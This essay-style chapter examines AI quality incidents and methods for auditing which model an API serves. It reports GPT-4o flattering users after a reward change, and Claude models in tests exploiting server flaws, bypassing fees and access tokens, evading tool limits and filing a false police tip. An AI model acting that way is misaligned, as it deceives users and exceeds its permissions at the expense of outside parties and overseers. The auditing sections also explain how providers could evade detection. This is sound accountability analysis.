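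Anthropic's first account was less complete than its later report. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on the company's status page on September 9, listed two problems and called both resolved. It did not mention foreign characters or corrupted text, although according to the later report the company had withdrawn the change that caused them a week earlier, on September 2. The routing problem was one of the two listed as resolved, but the later report says the fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms only by September 16 and was still not complete on Amazon's service. The company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on September 12. These gaps do not look like concealment, since engineers were still working through confusing reports. But the notice also stated that Anthropic never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors", while the company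 was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, again traced them to three changes. None altered the weights or the software that runs them, and none affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

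Anthropic deliberately made the first change on March 4, lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. A message in the program explained the new default, and most users kept it, though they could change it back. Many then found Claude Code less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

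The second change was meant to save computation, but it had a bug. When a conversation continues, the server can reuse work it stored on the previous turn (prompt caching). After an hour without activity, the stored work is gone, and the server must process the whole conversation again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic decided to remove Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation that had been idle for an hour. The software it released on March 26 instead removed older reasoning on every later turn. Claude could still see what it had done but progressively lost its record of why, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Each removal also prevented the server from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why users separately complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly.

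This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments hid it. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It later had two of its own models review the faulty code together with the surrounding code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

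The third change was a system prompt instruction meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss, and Anthropic released the instruction with the new model on April 16. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Because the figure comes from one test, Claude Code did not necessarily become 3% worse overall. An outsider would need many trials to notice a drop of that size.

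The day after the report appeared, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" though the models were not to blame (Willison 2026). A skeptic who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in March would have found it unchanged and might have told the complainers they were imagining things, but both sides would have been right about what they had measured.

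### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved the training and release of a GPT-4o update, which reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

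OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the trouble to too much weight on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) thought this post "relatively thin" and welcomed the one that followed on May 2. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) added that some of the company's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off, but had not named sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discourages the behavior. The standard tests and a trial on a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

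The mechanism follows from how reinforcement learning combines several rewards. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the main signal and $r_2$ predicts users' ratings. A frank reply might score 1.0 on the first and 0.4 on the second, and a flattering reply 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.88 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70, and training will push the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own, but they show how a company can produce a marked change in character without anyone having asked for it.

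The trial on users was a poor safeguard for the same reason. It measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it rewarded much the same quality as the new training signal and added little as a second check. The hands-on testers were the only independent check, and OpenAI overruled them because their doubts were subjective. The company has since said that it will let such doubts block a launch even when the measured results are good.

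OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little. Users identified the symptom themselves, but they needed OpenAI's second post to learn that some people inside the company had noticed it too. OpenAI had left this out of its first post and could have left it out of the second. The disclosure makes the episode look more like a misjudgment than an accident.

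### Unauthorized changes to Grok

The failures at xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, concerned who could change a prompt. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. When a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it explained the theory and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The remarks stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. Reporters who asked about the incident got no answer for more than a day.

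xAI then announced that at about 3:15 that morning an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. As VentureBeat reported, the company admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". That wording leaves out who did it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved. Without a name, a role or a motive, outsiders cannot tell whether a junior employee slipped through a gap or someone senior enough to ignore the rules did so. The remedy would be different in each case, because a stricter review does little to restrain a person with the authority to waive it.

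All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims* noted that this was the second time xAI had publicly blamed an unauthorized change. In February 2025, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. That time, an xAI executive partly explained the change, blaming an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had made it without asking. If one person could do this in February and another could get around the review in May, xAI's control over prompt changes was weak for at least three months.

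After the May incident, xAI started to publish Grok's prompts and promised extra checks so that employees could not change them without review. But in July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI apologized and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to software that prepared instructions for the bot. It said the underlying language model was not the cause.

Grok's failures were unusually easy to see. People notice within hours when a model raises one political topic everywhere. If someone had used the same gap to insert an instruction to be slightly less helpful on one topic, it might have gone unnoticed for months, and xAI's review would have been no more likely to catch it. The deletions also removed some of the evidence that outsiders could have used to work out what the prompt contained.

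### Actions on real websites

The reports discussed so far began with user complaints. In 2026 Anthropic also published accounts of incidents it found in its own records. These incidents occurred during tests and internal use, where there were no customers to report them.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) to find these cases. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January 2026, partly because it was collecting material for METR, the independent evaluator, to examine. It then widened the search to about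 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this turned up the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers a further search for less serious behavior. It describes four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a fee or an access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get around a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring works.

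The case that drew the most attention began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The false tip was therefore as much a failure of the test's design as of the model, and monitoring failed afterward.

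Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and the delay was actually 81 days. But the police would probably never have discovered the origin of a message marked as spam, so the disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic reports some embarrassing events that it could have kept quiet.

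Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, observed that the October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts searched, or how often the behavior occurred. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Claude does these things in one run out of a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic did not name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police department became publicly known as one of them through its own press release. The operator of one link-shortening service also contacted Anthropic, which suggests that such incidents can also come to light through the records of the websites involved.

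### From incidents to general claims

In both rounds of complaints about Claude, users were right that the service had become worse. Anthropic says it was not rationing quality to cope with heavy demand. The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence about motive, because Anthropic admitted the decline in detail and against its own interest, and users had already described the same symptoms. The evidence about motive comes almost entirely from the company.

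Outsiders can check some of the technical account. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends the effort setting and the request to delete earlier reasoning with each message. Someone who kept an old version could record its traffic and look for both. Anthropic shared the token-selection bug with the Google engineers responsible for the compiler, who could have contradicted that part of the 2025 report. Outsiders could not check the 0.8% and 16% figures. Even a perfect record of what the software did would not show why someone decided to make it do that.

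Anthropic's general assurances about model quality also need a careful reading. In September 2025 it wrote that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026 the wording was "We never intentionally degrade our models." Yet the April report describes how Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing that this would reduce quality somewhat. That choice is compatible with the April assurance if "models" means the weights and "degrade" excludes a setting that users can reverse. It is also consistent with the 2025 assurance, because the stated reason was waiting time. But Anthropic also listed as a benefit that medium effort made users' usage limits go further, and usage limits exist because computing power is scarce. A customer would therefore have been wrong to take the assurance to mean that Anthropic would not knowingly offer a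 weaker default to save computation. Anthropic's short-lived plan for invisible limits on Fable 5 is another reason not to read the assurance broadly.

Incident reports are a poor basis for the word "never" in any case, because companies choose what goes into them. Suppose a share $d$ of all harmful changes is deliberate, and a company reports a fraction $a$ of its accidents and a fraction $b$ of its deliberate reductions. Then the deliberate share of the reported cases is

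$$\frac{db}{db + (1-d)a}.$$

If 30% of a company's harmful changes were deliberate, and it reported half of its accidents but only 1% of the deliberate changes, fewer than 1% of its reported cases would be deliberate. A company that made no deliberate harmful changes would publish nearly the same reports. Honest, detailed accounts of accidents should therefore raise a reader's trust in the company's engineers, and perhaps in its candor generally, but they are weak evidence about how often it makes harmful changes deliberately.

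The time it took to deal with each fault suggests which kinds are likeliest to stay hidden.

| Fault | Days until the fix | Days until the detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's political replies, May 2025 | Less than 1 | 1, in a short statement |
| Claude Code's word limits | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 5 | 8 |
| Claude's corrupted output | 8 | 23 |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 | 28 |
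| Claude's misrouted requests | 30, longer on some platforms | 43 |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | 34 | 50, after a notice in the program at the start |
| False tip to the police | Does not apply | 83 |

Faults that anyone could recognize from a single reply mostly ended within days. Those that made answers somewhat worse for some people lasted two to five weeks, even though the company had full access to its own systems and, by its own account, wanted to find them. The word limits were an exception, which Anthropic found quickly because it was already investigating. A small deliberate reduction that affected only some users would look like the slow cases from outside, and nobody inside would be searching for it. The reports could not settle the accusations of sabotage against Anthropic in November 2026. They show that a company can weaken a service for weeks by accident, so a decline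 in quality is poor evidence of intent, but they do not rule it out.

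## Statistical tests of which model an API serves

An incident report covers a fault that the company found and chose to publish, but outsiders can sometimes check for themselves which model answers a request. They need a trusted copy of the advertised model, called a reference model. They send the same prompts to this copy and to the provider's API (the interface through which programs use a model), then compare the replies. A model usually words its answer differently each time, so a single pair of replies proves nothing, and they have to compare two collections of replies.

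Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ for the endpoint's probability. The claim under test, the null hypothesis, is that the two are the same for every prompt in the test:

$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x).$$

The auditor rejects this hypothesis if the collections differ more than chance would explain. The auditor sets the probability of flagging an honest endpoint by mistake in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. The power of the test is the probability that it flags an endpoint that does differ.

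### Comparing two collections of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how alike two replies are. Their kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

If each word is one token, "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" score 2. The auditor then takes three averages over replies to the same prompt: the similarity of two reference replies, of two endpoint replies, and of one reply from each. If both sources run the same model in the same way, all three averages should be about equal. If they don't, replies tend to resemble others from their own source more, and this quantity is above zero:

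$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k].$$

For this kernel the formula simplifies. Let $P_i(v)$ be the probability that the reference model has token $v$ at position $i$, and $Q_i(v)$ the same for the endpoint. A reference reply and an endpoint reply match at position $i$ with probability $\sum_v P_i(v)Q_i(v)$. Writing out the other two averages in the same way and combining all three gives

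$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sum_i \sum_v \big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2.$$

Suppose each reply is either "yes" or "no", and the reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the endpoint 60%. The discrepancy is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$.

The simplified formula also shows a weakness, because it treats each position separately. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, the discrepancy between them is zero. Gao and colleagues prove in the appendix to their 2024 preprint, *Model Equality Testing*, that such pairs exist. Other kernels can detect any difference given enough replies, but they may need a great many. One of them counts only exact duplicates, and a small collection of long replies may contain none.

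Two collections from the same model will also differ slightly, so the auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy chance can produce. In a permutation test, the auditor pools all the replies, repeatedly shuffles the labels "reference" and "endpoint", and recalculates the discrepancy after each shuffle. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original one, the p-value is 1.2%, and an auditor working at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead repeatedly drew both collections from the reference model to estimate chance variation. This can give the test more power but requires far more reference replies.

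They tried the test on known cases, using 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit copies from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 small updates to the weights, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

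In the summer of 2024 the team applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the team could run its own reference copies. The team used a stricter 1% significance level and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit copy. Under these rules, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed the test.

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed at least one test |
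|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Each audit cost less than a dollar, so price is no obstacle to checking an open model. A pass is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Many endpoints return plain text, so the team had to compare characters instead of tokens, and this cost power: in trials, the test caught an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, and it still passed everything. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

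A failed test also doesn't mean that the provider swapped the model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, but its replies were unusually similar to one another. A provider could get that similarity from the right model by running it at a lower temperature than the customer asked for.

### Ranking one reply among many

An audit is more convincing if its requests look like ordinary traffic. A provider that wanted to cheat could watch for well-known benchmark questions and repeated prompts, such as the same odd fragment of Wikipedia sent ten times. It could then answer those with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

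Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their method with this in mind. The auditor takes prompts from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations and sends each one to the endpoint only once. The reference model, which runs on the auditor's own machine, answers each prompt 100 times.

The reference model then provides a score for every reply, including the endpoint's. At each position it has a list of possible next tokens in order of probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen token's place in that list. A reply that always uses the most likely token scores 0, and unexpected words raise the score. Next the auditor finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the $m$ reference replies:

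$$r = \frac{1}{m}\big(\text{number with a lower score} + U \times \text{number with the same score}\big),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 37 of 100 reference replies have lower scores and none is tied, $r = 0.37$.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, its reply is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts the values of $r$ should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute whose wording surprises the reference model will produce too many values near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is. The auditor sorts the $n$ values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th of them, $r_{(k)}$, with the $k$-th of $n$ evenly spaced points, and adds up the squared gaps and a small constant:

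$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Four perfectly spaced values (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02. Four high ones (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95) give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 requests for each. They varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range, so a perfect test would score 1. When the substitute was the right model with a hidden prompt to ignore its safety training, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and the discrepancy test between 0.75 and 0.82. For 4-bit copies, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64, somewhat better than the discrepancy test. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of the three models.

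The ordinary-looking prompts make evasion harder, but a provider that knew the method could still use the genuine model to answer the prompts on which the substitute would score oddly. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against such a provider.

### When a provider swaps only some requests

A cautious cheat would not swap every request. Suppose the provider sends a random share $r$ of requests to another model, $A$, and the rest to the advertised one. The endpoint's replies then follow the mixture

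$$Q_r = (1-r)P + rA, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_r - P = r(A - P).$$

The difference the auditor is looking for shrinks in proportion to $r$. In the one-word example, suppose the advertised model outputs "yes" 80% of the time and the substitute 60%. If the provider swaps 10% of requests, customers get "yes" 78% of the time. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 2, and the discrepancy, which depends on the square of the gap, falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

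The random error in an estimated percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of replies. To see a gap one-tenth as large, the auditor must make the error one-tenth as large, which takes about 100 times as many replies. In general,

$$n \propto \frac{1}{r^2}.$$

A standard comparison of two percentages, at the 5% significance level and with 80% power, needs about 80 replies from each side to distinguish 80% from 60%, and about 6,500 to distinguish 80% from 78%. The increase is a little less than the 100-fold that the inverse-square rule predicts, because the spread of the replies changes too. By the same rule, detecting a substitute model that serves 1% of requests takes about 10,000 times as many replies as detecting a full swap.

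*API-TAIL*, a 2026 test, fit the rule well in its designers' experiments. Halving the share should require four times as many requests, so 100 requests at a share of 10% should work about as well as 400 at 5%. For three substitutes for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the power was 47%, 53% and 97% with 100 requests at 10%, and 49%, 57% and 96% with 400 at 5%.

The rule has an exception when the substitute sometimes writes things that the advertised model never would. One such reply is enough to prove the substitution, so the number of requests needed grows only as $1/r$. If the substitute serves 10% of requests, 29 requests give a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Closely related models rarely differ this clearly.

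Swapping a smaller share of requests is harder to detect, but it also saves the provider less per request. A provider that sends 10% of its requests to a model costing one-tenth as much saves 9% of its costs. All of this assumes that the provider chooses which requests to swap at random. If it swaps models only for certain customers or topics, $r = 0$ for an auditor whose requests fall outside those categories, and sending more of them will not reveal the swap.

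### Changes too small to see in text

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a paper from Berkeley, tested several ways to detect a provider that secretly quantizes a model. One was to train classifiers on thousands of replies from the original and quantized versions of four models. These classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, no better than chance, although similar classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time.

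The discrepancy test did little better. On smaller models, its power usually stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit copy. On larger models, its power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, when the provider used the 8-bit copy for a fifth of requests. Benchmarks didn't help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%, while on a set of hard science questions the 8-bit copy scored higher.

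These failures are partly good news for customers, because an 8-bit copy that writes almost the same text and gets almost the same scores as the original is nearly as good on the tasks tested. But customers who receive the copy still aren't getting the model they paid for, and it may be worse on tasks that nobody measured.

Comparing replies at temperature 0 did not work either. The team tried this with 100 prompts on two open models, and replies from the commercial endpoints never exactly matched those from the team's local copies, probably because of rounding and software differences.

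Log probabilities are a stronger signal, but they are noisy. With the same weights, the Berkeley team got slightly different values from different versions of the inference software and from two kinds of NVIDIA chip. An auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a slightly altered model may fall within it. Auditors also depend on providers to return log probabilities. Four of the 11 providers that the team surveyed in March 2025 returned none, and any of the others could stop. The team's preferred remedy was attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running.

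### When an honest endpoint fails

An endpoint can serve the right weights and still fail a test, because the provider's other settings also change the replies. Providers add system prompts, choose default temperatures and penalize repetition, often without documenting any of it.

A missing space can change a test's result. Zhu and colleagues found that the discrepancy test flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model in every trial. The endpoint dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place and ruined the position-by-position comparison. When they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

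Gao and colleagues also had to avoid mistaking a difference in prompt formatting for a difference in the model. Before a model sees a conversation, software wraps it in a template that marks who is speaking, and the standard template for Llama 3.1 also inserts the current date. By comparing token counts, the team worked out that the commercial endpoints were using the older template without the date, and they changed their own copies to match.

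In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often changing only the system prompt causes a false alarm. They ran five open models, with unchanged weights, under three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant" and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The discrepancy test flagged 10 of the 15 combinations and the rank test flagged 8. With the single space, the discrepancy test flagged three of the five models. Such changes are common in practice. The team checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and found that 44% had token counts inconsistent with the model's official template.

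A hidden system prompt changes the distribution of an API's replies, so a test that rejects the null hypothesis of identical distributions is correct. But the rejection doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. A customer who wants the exact behavior of the published weights has reason to complain about a hidden prompt, but that is a different complaint from being served another model. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints that failed in 2024 may have failed for no worse reason than a hidden prompt.

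### Designs that tolerate different settings

Three tests from 2026 try to allow for honest differences. *API-TAIL* widens the null hypothesis. It ran the reference model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and treated an endpoint as honest if it could be using any of them. The configurations varied in temperature, penalties and numerical precision, and included a default system prompt.

The auditor scores each reply by how surprising its tokens are to the reference model. Let $s_t$ be the surprise at token $t$ (minus the log of its probability), $H_t$ the surprise the reference model would show on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance. The score is

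$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

A change in settings tends to move all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. Replies from another model should still have unusual scores after this adjustment. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than any ordinary configuration would normally produce. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

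*API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that its designers took to be honest. With 200 requests and 10% of requests swapped, its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The discrepancy and rank tests had no power against a 10% swap once the designers raised those tests' thresholds to tolerate the same range of configurations, though they had to adapt both methods to make the comparison. *API-TAIL* was weak against one fairly plausible form of cheating, in which a provider keeps customers on an older model. When the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, as served by its developer, and the replies were long, the power never exceeded 7%, even with a quarter of requests swapped.

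*AgentProv*, a test by Wang and colleagues, compares the tools that models choose instead of the text they write. It gives the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three ways of sending an email. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and these preferences seem to come from training. The auditor presents 20 such situations 50 times each, with the tools in random order, and uses a version of the discrepancy test to compare the endpoint's choices with the reference model's.

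*AgentProv* and the two older tests all distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models. *AgentProv* has the advantage of fewer false alarms, with only one in the 15 system-prompt trials, but it is bad at detecting partial swaps. When the team mixed replies from GPT-4o with replies from the cheaper GPT-4o mini, the test passed the mixture once half the replies were genuine. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, it passed a mixture in which 60% came from the cheaper model. Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve so many genuine replies limits what a cheat can gain, but a reseller that could swap half its traffic undetected might still gain a lot.

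*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions about moderately obscure facts. All good models can give the height of Everest, and none can reliably give the number of seats in an obscure village hall. Between these extremes are facts for which a model gives the same answer every time while other models give a different one. A wrong answer that the model gives consistently is as useful for the test as a correct one, and perhaps more useful.

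The auditor has the reference model propose numerical facts, asks it about each one again under varied settings, and keeps the questions that the model answers consistently. In one comparison of four models, the reference model repeated its recorded answers to these questions 84–93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44–79% of the time.

To decide whether an endpoint disagrees too often, the auditor first measures how often the reference disagrees with itself, and takes a cautious upper estimate, $p_0$. If the endpoint gives $k$ mismatches in $n$ answers, the p-value is

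$$\Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0).$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, the team had 681 questions and a self-disagreement rate of 4.3%, which makes $p_0$ about 6%.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models in pairs and caught all 155 swaps that could have made economic sense for a provider. They had no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model, or in 28 later trials on a larger set of models that included new releases. Zero false alarms in 44 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. In 30 trials covering five models under six sets of instructions and settings, *KBF* raised no false alarms, while the discrepancy test flagged the genuine model 29 times. For partial swaps, *KBF* reached 95% power when the swapped share was between 15% and 55%, depending on the models. A full audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents, not counting the cost of preparing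 the questions.

### Unofficial resellers

The strongest evidence of wrongdoing concerns unofficial resellers of access to other companies' models, known as "shadow APIs". They serve people in countries where OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell, and the many students and researchers for whom the official prices are high. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, most of which had passed peer review. Individuals whose identity is unclear ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

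The team tested eight models at each of three resellers, using LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. The endpoints advertised as GPT-5 at two of the resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model that is far cheaper to run.

To test how reliable such results are, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the claimed model 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. The discrepancy test had a similar false-alarm rate but missed 19% of substitutes. Both methods may make more errors in practice, since the team controlled these endpoints and a real reseller adds unknown prompts and settings. Fang and colleagues found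 that LLMmap flagged the genuine model in 5 of 16 trials, and in 19 of 30 when they varied the instructions.

Four of the 11 mismatches are also odd because the closest match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, which would be a strange way to cut costs. The match between GLM-4-9B and two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 is doubtful too. On a set of competition mathematics problems, those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have scored far lower, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, solved only 3% of the problems. The endpoints did differ from the real GPT-5 in some way, but LLMmap probably matched them to the wrong model.

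Other cases are more convincing because separate kinds of evidence agree. One reseller's version of DeepSeek-Reasoner, which works through problems before answering, matched DeepSeek-Chat, which does not. It also failed the discrepancy test and scored 39 points too low on the mathematics problems.

A correct match does not guarantee good service either. At all three resellers, LLMmap identified the model as genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet the model answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through the resellers, against 84% through Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money, which would make its answers worse without changing which model was served.

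Fang and colleagues found fewer problems when they audited 28 endpoints at six resellers. Seven failed, six of them serving Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the study. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and one or two false alarms would not be surprising in 28 tests at the 5% level. But one reseller's versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with the reference on 48% and 44% of questions, which is hard to explain by chance or a stray system prompt.

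It is unclear whether paying more helps. Zhang and colleagues found no link between a reseller's price and how far its accuracy fell, but their sample of 24 endpoints was too small to rule one out. Fang and colleagues compared cheaper and more expensive versions of the same Claude models on seven platforms. For Opus, the cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version failed on one.

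Besides costing customers money, model substitution can mislead safety researchers, who may test "Gemini 2.5 Flash" through a reseller and publish results about a different model. In one experiment, replies to disguised harmful requests scored 0.90 for harmfulness from Google's endpoint and about 0.67 from the resellers. A paper based on the resellers' replies would have made the real model look safer than it was.

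### Closed models have no independent reference

What an auditor can prove depends on where the reference comes from.

| Test | What it compares | Typical audit | Reference it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy test | Matching positions in replies | 200 to 250 requests | Weights or a trusted endpoint |
| Rank test | How surprising each reply is | 100 requests | Weights, or an endpoint that returns detailed probabilities |
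| *API-TAIL* | The number of very surprising replies | 200 requests | Weights |
| *AgentProv* | Choices among equivalent tools | 1,000 requests | Weights or a trusted endpoint |
| *KBF* | Answers to obscure factual questions | 105 to 681 questions, for the first 16 models | A trusted endpoint |

When a lab publishes its weights, outsiders can test the lab's own endpoint. *API-TAIL* tested the developer's endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B, and it passed. This result still depended on a judgment about what counts as honest. The developer was already known to apply a repetition penalty, and when the ordinary configurations did not include penalties, the test flagged the endpoint 27% of the time.

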